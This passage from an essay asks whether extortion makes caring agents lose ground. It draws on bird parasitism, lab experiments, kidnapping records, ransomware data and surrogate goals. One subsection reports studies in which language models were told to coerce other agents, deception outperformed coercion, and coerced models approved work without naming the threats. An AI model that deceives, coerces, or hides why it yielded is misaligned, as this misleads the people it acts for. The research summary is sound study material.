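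They inferred that if a host population accepts foreign eggs, retaliators must be present. That inference is too strong. Their own model predicts that every host will accept foreign eggs, even without retaliators, when rejecting an egg harms the host more than raising the chick does. Hosts might also accept foreign eggs because they have not yet evolved to recognise them, which is one of the explanations competing with Zahavi's proposal.

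### The warbler's attachment to its eggs

If the warbler experiment is right, something very like extortion can arise between animals that don't plan or understand it. It is enough that cowbirds leave more offspring if they destroy the nests of warblers that reject their eggs, and that warblers leave more offspring if they tolerate the eggs. Restif (2013), in *An offer you cannot refuse*, modelled a case that doesn't even involve learning, in which germs become more deadly when the body's immune system attacks them. Hosts could then evolve a weaker immune response, although Restif noted that evidence for such behaviour outside birds remains scarce.

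The bird studies give much less support to the idea that extortion erodes the value under threat. Cowbirds could not extort a warbler that was indifferent to its eggs, but that warbler would leave no descendants. Selection therefore acts on how warblers respond to foreign eggs without reducing their care for the nest. Under the mafia hypothesis, warblers benefit from tolerating cowbird eggs because they care for their nests. Bob's concern for distant animals has no such protection, because it does not increase his wealth or the number of his children.

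Cowbirds also can't replace warblers the way callous agents might replace caring ones. They depend on other birds to raise their young, though with over a hundred host species, they can survive the loss of one. Hoover and Robinson warned that nest destruction could further endanger some hosts. In that case a whole population would decline, but its members would care for their eggs as much as before.

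Deliberate agents can respond to threats in ways the birds can't. In the 2014 model, parasites would raise no young if every host always rejected, but that rule can't hold because any single host does better by giving in after its nest has been destroyed. Warblers can't agree to hold firm, and a cowbird has to lay an egg in a particular warbler's nest to find out that the warbler rejects eggs. Bob can tell Alice in advance that he won't pay. Alice has a reason to listen because she would lose $500 by carrying out her threat, whereas a cowbird that can profit by destroying the nest anyway would have none.

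## Laboratory experiments on giving in to threats

Unlike warblers, people can notice that someone is exploiting them and refuse to comply, even if refusing leaves them worse off. Economists and psychologists have measured how often people do this and how much they will give up for others. Few experiments combine the two by threatening something a person values for its own sake, so most of the evidence on whether caring makes people easier to extort comes from separate studies of refusal and of sacrifice for others.

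### Playing against an extorter

Press and Dyson's theory predicts that a player who keeps trying to earn more will end up cooperating fully with an extorter. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested this with 60 biology students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against a computer program, without knowing that the opponent was a program or how long the game would last. According to a later reanalysis, *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, the payoffs were those of the standard game at 10 cents a point, so steady mutual cooperation earned each player 30 cents a round.

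Two of the four programs were extorters. The stronger one enforced the same three-to-one split of the gains as Alice, and the milder one enforced a three-to-two split. The other two programs used generous strategies.

Both extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, as expected from the theory. But they made only 19 to 21 cents a round, while the generous programs made about 24. Students cooperated 34% of the time with extortionate programs and 68% with generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one in thirty facing a generous program.

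A student who always cooperated with the stronger extorter would have earned about €11.40 over the game, but students earned €7.65 on average. Their resistance cost them nearly €4 each and cost the program almost €11. Hilbe and colleagues regard this as a form of costly punishment, and more than half of the participants said that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

Some students may have failed to work out which choices earned them the most. The researchers doubt that this explains the gap, because the generous programs were just as complicated and gave similar rewards for cooperating. But extorters were harder to learn about. After both players defected, an extorter always defected again, while the stronger generous program sometimes cooperated. To find out how an extorter would respond to cooperation, a student therefore had to cooperate alone and earn nothing that round.

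Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether the length of the game and what players knew about their opponent made a difference. They had 256 students in China play against either the stronger extorter or the stronger generous program from the German experiment. Games lasted about 60 or about 500 rounds. Some students knew that they faced a fixed computer program, while the rest were told only that they faced a fixed opponent.

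| | About 60 rounds | About 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Students knew it was a program | No significant difference | Extorter earned 30% more |
| Students didn't know | Generous program earned more | Generous program earned more |

Extortion did better only when students played a long game and knew what they were playing against. They then cooperated with the extorter 56% of the time in the first 100 rounds and 76% in the last 100. When students played 500 rounds without knowing this, they cooperated with the extorter less and less.

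Even with both advantages, the extorter took a long time to do better than mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3 points a round. It averaged 2.94 over the whole game and 3.13 in the last 60 rounds, well short of the 3.73 it could have earned against a student who always cooperated.

People may care less about being fair to a machine, or about a machine being fair to them. They may also see that refusing won't change how a fixed program behaves, so punishing it wastes money. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Wang and colleagues left open whether people would treat a human with a fixed strategy the same way.

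Human extorters have had mixed success. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort their partners but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation collapse. Extorters also benefit from having more power than their partners. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), 13 of the 29 players in a stronger position behaved as extorters. These extorters earned 27.1 cents a round, while the other players in the stronger position earned 22.1 and the extorters' partners earned 16.1.

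In these games, concern for fairness made people harder to extort but also cost them money. The games didn't test concern for a third party whom the extorter could hurt.

### Paying to spare a stranger pain

An extorter can exploit people's concern for strangers only if they will give something up to protect them. Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014) measured this with mildly painful electric shocks in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*. According to Oxford University's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*, 80 people each made about 150 choices between different sums of money and different numbers of shocks. The shocks were sometimes for the person choosing and sometimes for an anonymous stranger, but the person choosing always kept the money. The choices were secret, and the researchers carried out one of them.

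On average, people gave up 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p per shock to spare the stranger. They wanted 30p for each extra shock to themselves and 50p for each extra shock to the stranger. At the rates people paid to prevent shocks, someone who threatened to give a stranger 20 shocks could extract about £8 from the average participant, compared with £4 for threatening the participant directly.

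That probably overstates the effect, because the participants were deciding whether to profit from someone else's pain, while Bob would be paying to prevent it. *Social redistribution of pain and money* (2015) suggests that people are particularly reluctant to make money from others' pain. When its participants divided shocks that they couldn't trade for money, only 15 of 47 took more than half for themselves. In *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* (2025), which used a version of the money-for-pain task, the extra concern for strangers disappeared when people stood to lose money instead of gaining it, a situation closer to extortion.

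People's willingness to sacrifice for others also depends on what they have to give up. *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* (2017) confirmed that people give up more money to spare others pain than to spare themselves, but found that they were unwilling to suffer pain for someone else's benefit. An extorter would probably do better asking them for money than asking them to take the shocks. People in the 2014 study were also much less generous to charity, giving only about 20% of their winnings at the end.

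Still, someone who cared about a stranger's pain only as much as their own would pay about £4 to prevent the 20 shocks, while a callous person would pay nothing. Participants with more psychopathic traits were more willing to harm both strangers and themselves. Oxford University suggests this could reflect a general insensitivity to pain. If so, these participants would be harder to extort with threats to hurt either them or a stranger.

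### Values that people refuse to trade

The shock experiments treat concern for others as having a price, but some people say no price would be high enough. Psychologists call the values these people are protecting sacred values, which need not be religious.

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about such values. Each participant considered one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one set of deals, given to the students, the first version had Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. The second added $1,000 a year for ten years for each Palestinian family. The third replaced the money with Israel formally giving up what it believed was its sacred right to the West Bank.

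All the participants opposed the compromises, but only some regarded the issue as sacred, including 46% of the settlers and more than 80% of the refugees. The money softened opposition among people who did not regard the issue as sacred, but it increased anger and support for violence among those who did. A symbolic concession by the other side reduced both. Among the students, for example, it cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by about half, although it didn't make people more confident that the deal would work.

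Two of the deals offered an end to violence instead of money. Settlers imagined living free from war and terrorism, and refugees imagined living free from Israeli aggression. These deals are the closest the study comes to a threat, because accepting them would lift a danger. They too hardened opposition among people who held the issue sacred. *What Sustains Wars*, a 2025 paper on the will to fight, likewise warns that using material incentives or punishments to sway the most committed fighters could backfire.

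This makes a sacred value a poor thing for an extorter to demand, but perhaps a good thing to threaten. If Alice asked a settler to hand over land, he might refuse angrily. But if she demanded money and threatened to destroy a holy site, a settler who thought no benefit could justify losing the site might pay almost anything. The experiment didn't test such threats, and its deals were hypothetical.

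Anger can have a similar effect. In *Interpersonal effects of expressed anger and sorrow in morally charged negotiation*, Dehghani, Carnevale and Gratch (2014) asked 332 Americans to imagine that an earthquake had cut off their town. They had to divide medicine, food, water and money with another family, and both families had a sick baby. The opponent made the same fixed series of offers to everyone, but showed some participants an angry face and others a sad one. Before the negotiation, 44% of participants said that nobody should give up the medicine, however great the benefits.

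| Participant's view of the medicine | Packs conceded to an angry opponent | Packs conceded to a sad opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Sacred | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Not sacred | 0.48 | 0.24 |

There were only three packs of medicine, and the table shows how far participants reduced their demands between their first and last offers. Anger won concessions from people who saw the medicine as an ordinary good, but almost none from those who saw it as sacred. People in the second group gave up more to someone who looked sad than to someone who looked angry, so an exploiter might do better by appearing to be in need.

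The effects were small, and participants received a flat $1 however well they negotiated. It made no difference whether the babies had a deadly infection or a minor cold, which suggests participants didn't treat the scenario as a matter of life and death. An angry face is also not a threat, since the opponent never said what would happen if the participant refused.

### Bargaining with a destructive button

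*Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option* (Heinicke, Mill and Orzen, 2024) reports an experiment with a threat similar to Alice's button. In it, 742 people bargained online in pairs over 100 tokens, with 60 seconds to agree. If they failed, each received an amount announced in advance, between 30 and 60 tokens. In some pairs, one player could then press a button that left the other with nothing and the player who pressed it with 9 tokens. The players met only once, so a player who wanted only money had no reason to press it.

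About 85% of holders never pressed the button, and it went unpressed in more than 97% of encounters. But targets lost an average of 2.5 tokens compared with bargaining without a button, while holders made no significant gain. Part of the loss came from the few holders who pressed. The button also made people more likely to accept bad deals, such as sharing 100 tokens when walking away would have given them 60 each.

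In another version, the holder could activate the button during the talks, and the target would see this. Targets' offers rose by about 8 tokens after activation. The table compares four situations from this version with what the coco value would give a holder committed to pressing the button if talks failed.

| Target's and holder's payoffs if talks fail and nobody presses | Change for the target | Change for the holder | Holder's gain under the coco value |
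|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 60 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 30 and 30 | −2.3 | +0.1 | 4.5 |
| 40 and 30 | −3.7 | +1.7 | 9.5 |
| 60 and 30 | −9.8 | +6.7 | 19.5 |

Targets did worst when they had the most to lose and the holder of the button had the least, as the theory of leverage predicts. But even then the holder gained only about a third of what the coco value predicts, probably because nothing committed the holder to pressing the button. Targets still feared it, and in most situations participants expected holders to press it more often than they did. Participants thought anger would be the main reason for pressing, but holders most often mentioned retaliation and curiosity.

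Heinicke and colleagues note that experienced negotiators might use such a button better, and that real threats can have far greater consequences than losing tokens. We can also learn little about kindness from their experiment, because the targets were vulnerable only in having more money to lose, and a selfish target would have lost just as much.

### Language models under threat

Researchers have begun to test AI systems in similar situations. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, knew of no earlier study specifically of coercion between AI agents. In one of their tests, two language models negotiated a meeting time for their users. The researchers told one model to coerce the other and gave it tools for imposing penalties. The coercing model sometimes got its preferred time, but talks that ended without a deal largely offset this gain. Deceiving the other model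 worked much better, raising the deceiver's average score by nearly 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In separate tests, models deciding whether to approve another model's work approved it somewhat more often under coercion, but they never cited threats as their reason, even threats to harm a named person. The researchers had told all the coercing models to coerce others, so the results don't show how often models would do it unprompted.

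For *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios in which a language model had to decide on its user's behalf whether to give in to a threat. In one, Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. In a matching version, she threatens to burn $100 of her own money, which would do Bob no harm. The researchers wanted the model to respond to both threats in the same way, so that Alice could make the harmless one instead.

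Instructing the model to do this worked poorly, but two other methods worked much better. In one, the researchers fine-tuned an old model, GPT-3.5, by training it further on examples. The other split the task into three steps, in which the model detected a harmless threat, translated it into the equivalent harmful one, and responded to the translation without seeing the original. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

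Neither study compared models that cared about bystanders with models that didn't, so they can't show whether caring models concede more.

### What short games leave out

Even if an experiment showed that caring people concede more, their values wouldn't necessarily decline. Whether they did would depend on whom they were competing with, as in the evolutionary models. The extorting programs beat the German students they played but earned less than the generous programs.

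In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), players who behaved like extorters outscored their partners over 49 rounds but earned less than generous players in another group. They earned more than the generous players only when the researchers added a €10 bonus for outcompeting others. Their partners' resistance did not make them more cooperative.

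People can also deliberately choose extorters to represent them. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), members of subgroups voted for representatives to play a game where everyone had to contribute towards a shared target. They tended to choose representatives who got the other subgroups to contribute while giving less themselves. A caring voter could make the same choice to protect their own group.

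Losses couldn't build up in any of these experiments. In the button game, someone who made a bad deal started the next round with the same number of tokens to divide, and the researchers paid participants for only one round. In the repeated games, a player's earnings didn't affect their later bargaining power. The experiments also didn't measure whether people who gave in came to care less about what they had been protecting.

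The stakes were also small. The German students gave up less than €4 each to resist extortion, and the largest sum at stake in a single choice about shocks was £20. People might refuse a threat on principle when refusing costs them that little, but give in if refusing could lead to someone's death.

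## Records of kidnapping and ransomware

Unlike the extorters in the laboratory, kidnappers and ransomware gangs threaten lives. A kidnapper demands money or political concessions for a hostage's release. A ransomware gang breaks into an organization's computers, locks or copies the files, and demands money to unlock them or keep them private. Records of both crimes show whom extorters choose, what happens when targets refuse, and how targets change afterwards, but they are incomplete because people who pay often hide it and extorters don't report their failures.

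### Whether concessions invite more kidnappings

The United States has officially refused to make concessions to terrorist kidnappers since March 1973, when the Palestinian group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum, Sudan. President Nixon said publicly that his government would not give in to blackmail, and hours later the group murdered two Americans and a Belgian. Officials defend the policy mainly as a deterrent.

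Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, studied how concessions affect the number of kidnappings. They treated kidnappings as random events that arrive at some average rate, and looked for dates when that rate changed. They estimated that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more from 1978 to 2013.

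*Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) reviews this work and includes the study's figures on how often kidnappers won concessions. Jenkins wrote it for the RAND Corporation, a research organization that has studied hostage-taking since 1972.

| Nationality of the hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% of cases | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
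| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries reputed to pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The recorded differences between these countries are smaller than their reputations suggest. Even the ten countries reputed to pay made recorded concessions in fewer than a quarter of cases. Either a modest difference in behaviour has a very large effect on kidnappers, or many secret payments are missing from the data. European governments deny paying, but the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, sees plenty of evidence that they do.

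Jenkins found little historical evidence that refusing kidnappers' demands reduces kidnapping. The University of Maryland's terrorism database lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, about eight a year. There were 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, and 118 in the 1990s, and the number did not clearly fall after the policy of refusal began. Brandt and colleagues could reply that a softer policy would have led to more kidnappings. With so few cases a year, a real effect would be hard to see.

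Kidnappers also have to know whom they are taking. In a 2015 study for the US military academy at West Point, which Jenkins discusses, Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton concluded that jihadists often seize whoever they happen to come across. In some countries criminal gangs take anyone they can and sell the hostages to terrorists. The rise that Brandt and colleagues found among Europeans may partly reflect al-Qaeda's kidnappings in North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons.

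Other kidnappers know the policy and don't care about it. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings. Most were apparently criminals after cash, who would take a family's money as readily as a government's. Terrorists who want publicity almost always get it, whether or not anyone pays. They would get much less if the public didn't care about hostages, so concern for hostages can reward kidnappers even when a government refuses every demand.

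Jenkins thinks, with some hesitation, that the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusal deters it. Brazil released 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador in June 1970, and 70 for the Swiss ambassador after his abduction that December. In Argentina the government refused to make concessions, so guerrillas turned to companies that would pay, and raised their demands from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. When foreign companies brought their expatriate staff home, the kidnappers took local employees, whom the companies felt equally obliged to rescue.

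Jenkins thinks catching kidnappers and breaking up their organizations matters more than any policy on concessions. American families routinely pay ransoms in criminal kidnappings in the United States, but the crime is fairly rare there because the police usually catch the kidnappers. This fits Baumann's suggestion that the prospect of legal retaliation keeps extortion rare.

### What refusal costs the hostages

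*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a study by the Washington think tank New America, compared what happened to 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants, and pirates took hostage between 2001 and 2016. Among hostages of jihadist groups, 81% of those from EU countries other than Britain regained their freedom, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. The Islamic State held four Americans in Syria, all of whom died, and 16 continental Europeans, 14 of whom came home.

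The study found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. Kidnappers took 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens, and 137 Britons. Britain and France have similar populations and lost similar numbers, though Britain refuses to pay ransoms and France reportedly pays them. The United States has nearly five times as many people as France but lost only 1.6 times as many. That might suggest deterrence, but the comparison depends on how many citizens of each country were within kidnappers' reach, which nobody has counted. The number of recorded hostages also varies between databases. The Maryland database has 94 kidnappings of Americans from 2000 to 2016, fewer than half of New America's total, which includes hostages taken by pirates.

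Even if Brandt and colleagues are right about deterrence, refusing to pay may leave more people in captivity or dead. Suppose paying raises kidnappings by 80%, their estimate for the European Union without Britain. Jihadists would then take 180 people from a country that pays for every 100 they took from one that refuses. At the British rate of release, 67 of the 100 would not come home, compared with 34 of the 180 at the continental rate. Paying would have to multiply kidnappings by about three and a half before as many people from the paying country failed to come home.

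This comparison leaves out the suffering of the extra 80 hostages who are freed, and whatever the kidnappers do with the money. Ransoms made up at most 4% of the Islamic State's income in 2014, according to New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*, but they may matter more to smaller groups. Policy also explains only part of the gap in release rates, since jihadists were fighting American and British troops. But they are hostile to France too, and French hostages came home more often. Of the 16 French deaths in the data, 12 came after France tried to take a harder line in 2010, with fewer ransoms and more rescue attempts.

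A government that cares about its citizens could reasonably choose to pay ransoms or to refuse. Refusing protects people whom kidnappers might take later but puts those they already hold at greater risk.

### How insurers keep ransoms low

Companies and charities that send staff to dangerous places can buy kidnap insurance, much of it through Lloyd's of London, a marketplace of many insurers. In *Kidnap* (2019), Anja Shortland describes how about twenty of these insurers share information and follow a common procedure for dealing with kidnappers.

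The insurers first press their clients to make themselves hard to kidnap. If a kidnapping happens anyway, experienced negotiators bargain slowly and hard despite threats of violence. They also arrange the delivery of the money, which is dangerous for both sides. Afterwards the insurers confidentially share the details with one another, so that a high payment in one case doesn't become the starting point for the next. According to Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market*, about 98% of insured victims of criminal kidnappings come back safely. Kidnappers have a reason to keep hostages alive, because negotiators will not deal with someone known for killing them.

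The size of ransoms determines how many people go into kidnapping. Shortland argued in *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (2017) that unusually high profits create kidnapping booms. For example, if a kidnapping costs a gang $40,000 in guards, hideouts, and risk, a $50,000 ransom gives it little reason to expand, but a $1 million ransom will attract competitors.

Yudkowsky's policy of giving in at random also limits what extorters earn, but it lets them carry out some of their threats. Insurers instead pay a small ransom almost every time, which is much better for the hostage. However, slow bargaining prolongs the captivity, and families and negotiators suffer through it. Bargaining also works only on kidnappers who want money more than a death or publicity.

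The arrangement depends on insurers cooperating, because any one of them could get its client back sooner by paying more, and the others would then face higher demands. Conversable Economist's *The economics of kidnap insurance* (2017) notes that insurers also find it harder to hold demands down when governments or uninsured families pay large ransoms. A caring target who pays a large ransom may therefore leave other caring targets worse off.

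### Attacks on hospitals

If extorters look for targets with the most to lose, hospitals should be among their preferred targets. *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals, Clinics, and Other Health Care* (Neprash, McGlave and colleagues, 2022) reports 374 attacks on American health care providers between 2016 and 2021, rising from 43 a year to 91. At least 44% disrupted care, for instance by forcing ambulances to go elsewhere. These figures are probably underestimates, since about one attack in five was missing from the federal database of health data breaches.

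Ransomware attacks on hospitals can be fatal. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) matched attacks with records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, and found that in-hospital deaths rose by 34% to 38% among patients already in hospital when an attack began. An earlier version of the paper (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) found no rise in deaths among patients admitted to neighbouring hospitals, which took in most of the displaced patients.

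Concern for patients can lead a clinic to pay a ransom. New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) reported on a clinic that told its negotiator it could not leave people without health care. The attackers wanted $1.5 million, the negotiator got them down to $435,000 over a weekend, and the clinic was running again by the end of Monday.

It is harder to show that gangs choose hospitals for this reason. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* (McGlave, Nikpay and colleagues, 2023) compared 163 American hospitals that suffered an attack with 4,368 that did not.

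| | Attacked hospitals | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Major trauma centre | 23.9% | 12.9% |
| Has an obstetric unit | 68.7% | 47.1% |
| Average net operating revenue | $361 million | $222 million |
| Makes a profit | 77.1% | 69.8% |
| Non-profit organization | 77.3% | 86.0% |
| In a rural area | 26.4% | 48.9% |

Gangs may be choosing hospitals where delay is most dangerous. They may also be choosing rich hospitals, or getting into large ones more often because those have more employees to trick. The researchers compared one characteristic at a time and couldn't observe failed attacks, so they couldn't separate these explanations. Documents from the Trickbot gang are better evidence of deliberate targeting, because they show that the gang planned to attack health care during the COVID-19 pandemic.

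Newer figures show different trends. The FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks on health care in 2025, according to the American Hospital Association (2026), more than the combined ransomware attacks and data breaches in any other sector. Manufacturing had the most ransomware attacks in 2024, with 258, so the health care count rose. But the research site Comparitech counted 445 attacks on health care providers worldwide in 2025, nearly the same as the 437 in 2024. Jiang, Ross and Bai (2025), in *Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems*, found that reported health data breaches involving ransomware fell from 222 in 2021 to 165 in 2023.

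The hospital association's cybersecurity adviser believes gangs pick health care because they expect a big payout. An FBI official quoted by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, described the attacks on hospitals, schools, and city governments as indiscriminate.

Many other targets are vulnerable for reasons unrelated to compassion. Coveware, a firm that handles ransomware cases, reports in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) that software companies made up 17.2% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026 and health care 14.1%. Some of the largest payments came from law firms, after a gang called Silent Ransom stole their clients' files and threatened to publish them. Even a completely selfish law firm would want to keep those files private, since it would lose clients if the files leaked.

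### Fewer victims pay, but attacks continue

The security firms Chainalysis and Coveware have published estimates of how many ransomware victims pay. Their figures measure different things, because Chainalysis traces cryptocurrency payments and Coveware reports on its own clients. The Chainalysis figures below come from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, and the Coveware figures come from Briefly's *No one pays ransomware demands anymore* and Paganini (2025), *Ransomware payments hit record low*.

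| Year | Chainalysis | Coveware |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | About 85% |
| 2022 | 78.9% | – |
| 2023 | 72.2% | – |
| 2024 | 63.8% | 28% (early in the year) |
| 2025 | 28.8% | 23% (third quarter) |

The two firms' estimates for 2024 differ widely, so the levels are unreliable, but both series fall steeply. Coveware reported another record low in the second quarter of 2026, when 15% of clients paid if the gang had only stolen data.

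One reason is that victims have learned not to trust the gangs. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found it had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026 a gang stole customer records from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have them deleted, but another criminal group turned out to have samples of the data and the victims' names.

Victims' refusals to pay have not stopped ransomware attacks. The number of attacks claimed by gangs rose by 50% in 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, while traced payments stayed at about $820 million. By Chainalysis's figures, about a third fewer victims paid than in 2024, and the average payment was about 50% larger. Gangs have reasons to exaggerate their successes, so the true rise in attacks may be smaller.

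A ransomware gang is harder to deter than Alice. It loses almost nothing by withholding a decryption key or publishing stolen files, and it has already paid for the break-in by the time the victim decides whether to pay. Chainalysis put the median payment in 2025 at nearly $60,000. If 28.8% of victims pay that much, an attack brings in about $17,000 on average, and occasional huge payments raise that average. Attacks would become unprofitable only if the average fell below the cost of an attack, which is low because gangs can rent ready-made ransomware.

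Ransomware gangs have also adjusted their demands as large companies increasingly refuse to pay. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes how the Akira gang attacks many mid-sized companies and asks for less, so it gets paid more often than average.

### How targets adapt

Targets have responded by making themselves harder to attack, keeping backups, buying insurance, and refusing to pay, with mixed success. Backups let a victim restore locked files but don't stop a gang from publishing stolen ones, and gangs have increasingly turned to theft. Health care providers also seem to have become less able to rely on backups. Neprash and colleagues found public reports of recovery from backups in 35% of attacks in 2016 but only 14% in 2021, although the number of reported recoveries fell only from 15 to 13.

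Cyber insurers have not managed to hold ransoms down the way kidnap insurers do. *Insurance as Crime Governance*, a report by the British defence think tank RUSI that drew on a workshop of 25 specialists, found that cyber insurers had struggled to agree on minimum security standards or on how best to negotiate. It also found that competition for customers had kept them from creating institutions to protect their common interest.

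None of these records shows targets coming to care less about what extorters threaten, though none of the studies set out to measure this. The US government has combined a refusal to pay with more concern for hostages. In 2015 it created a special unit to coordinate their recovery and appointed someone to work with their families, and President Obama confirmed that the government would not prosecute families who paid.

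The closest thing to a change in values is a change in attitudes to paying. From the 16th to the 19th century, Muslim pirates seized Christian captives, and two Spanish religious orders specialized in buying them back. American churches collected "redemption money" for captured sailors. Jenkins observes that Americans once saw paying ransom as a noble goal, even a religious duty, but now tend to see it as weak and dishonourable. People who refuse to pay may still care about the captives, and centuries of ransom demands did not end that concern.

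Extortion could also make a value less common by ruining the people or organizations that hold it. Neprash and colleagues mention news reports of medical practices that closed after an attack because they couldn't face restoring their systems. But the losses are small compared with the whole sector. Attacks hit 163 of 4,531 American hospitals over six years, or about 0.6% a year. US hospital care costs about $2 trillion a year, nearly 7% of national income. All the ransomware payments Chainalysis traced in 2025, from every kind of victim, came to less than 0.05% of that $2 trillion.

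## Protecting a value without giving it up

Indifference would protect a target of extortion more completely than refusing, bargaining or building defences, since nobody can extort someone through something they don't mind losing. Derek Parfit described a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and called it Schelling's answer to armed robbery.

A robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open a safe full of gold, or he will start shooting the man's children one by one. The police can't arrive in time. Opening the safe might not save anybody, because the robber would still have a reason to kill witnesses who could describe his car. Ignoring the threat is also dangerous, since the robber might shoot one child to prove that he is serious. The man drinks a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He then says that he loves his children and asks the robber to kill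 them. When the robber tortures him, he complains of the agony and asks for more. Threats no longer work on the man, so the robber can only flee.

Parfit concluded that, on any plausible theory of rationality, it was rational for the man to make himself irrational for a while. He took the drug because he loved his children, and it worked by stopping him from acting on that love. People who care about the victims of a threat may therefore have a reason to stop caring about them, or to seem to, for the victims' sake.

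### The cost of indifference

The drug suits the man's problem unusually well because the robber can see its effects, it wears off once the danger has passed, and the children need little else from their father in the meantime. Bob's concern for animals, however, could attract threats for as long as he has it, so he would have to give it up for good.

Suppose Bob pays fifty farmers $10 a year each to avoid cruelty that he would have paid $1,000 per farm to prevent. By his present values, he gains $49,500 a year from those deals. Alice extorts $1,000 a year from him by threatening other animals. If he became indifferent to animals, Alice could no longer extort him, but he would also stop paying the farmers. By his present values, he would lose about fifty times as much as he saved. Indifference makes more sense for someone who can help animals only by paying ransoms.

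Even then, it protects Bob's money better than it protects his value. If everyone who cared about animals did the same, extorters would have no reason to threaten animals, but callous values would have replaced caring ones, and nobody would be left to defend animals from ordinary cruelty.

Bob could instead pretend not to care, which seems easier. Baumann points out in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* that a threatener who misreads its target's values can't find the most effective threat. But Bob's contracts with fifty farmers show what he cares about, and he can't recruit allies to a cause he pretends to despise. Alice could also test him by harming a few animals and watching how he reacts.

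### Surrogate goals

One proposed way for an agent to protect a value is to adopt a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal meant to draw threats away from what the agent really cares about. Baumann's example in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* is preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 while at the Center, a London research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems. Baumann published and named the idea a year later.

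Suppose Alice could make such a sphere for $490, which is $10 less than it costs her to press her button.

1. Before anyone threatens him, Bob changes his goals so that he dreads the sphere as much as losing his $10,000, and he makes sure that Alice knows.
2. Alice wants $1,000 from him. The sphere frightens him as much as the button does and costs her slightly less, so she threatens to make the sphere.
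3. Bob responds exactly as he would have responded to the button. If he would have paid, he pays.
4. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the world contains one more platinum sphere and Bob still has his $10,000.

The table assumes that Bob gives in 60% of the time and that Alice always carries out her threat when he refuses. It measures his losses by his original values.

| | Alice threatens to press the button | Alice threatens to make the sphere |
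|---|---|---|
| Bob's loss if he pays | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Bob's loss if he refuses | $10,000 | $0 |
| Bob's average loss | $4,600 | $600 |
| Alice's average gain | $400 | $404 |

Both do better, but Bob still hands over as much money as before. Baumann acknowledges that a surrogate goal doesn't prevent the loss of resources. A target who always pays gains nothing from having one, and if a group kept paying, its share would shrink just as fast, however harmless the threats were. Surrogate goals therefore help the animals a lot but do very little to stop callous agents from gaining on caring ones.

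Bob can't avoid paying by reminding himself that the sphere is harmless. If Alice expected him to ignore it, she would go back to threatening the button. He has to dread the sphere, or at least act as if he does.

The choice of surrogate matters too. Platinum spheres of that size almost never occur naturally, so dreading them wouldn't distract Bob from his other goals. He could also make the dread dormant, so that he minds a sphere only if someone makes it to carry out a threat, but he would then need a reliable way to tell threats from trade. "Prevent murder" would be a bad surrogate for someone afraid of dying, because one death threat would target both goals. It also helps if Bob dreads bigger spheres more, because an extorter can then raise the stakes by threatening a bigger sphere instead of adding the real harm. Baumann also considers surrogates chosen so that carrying out a threat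 against them would be good by the agent's original values, but he thinks this version is especially brittle.

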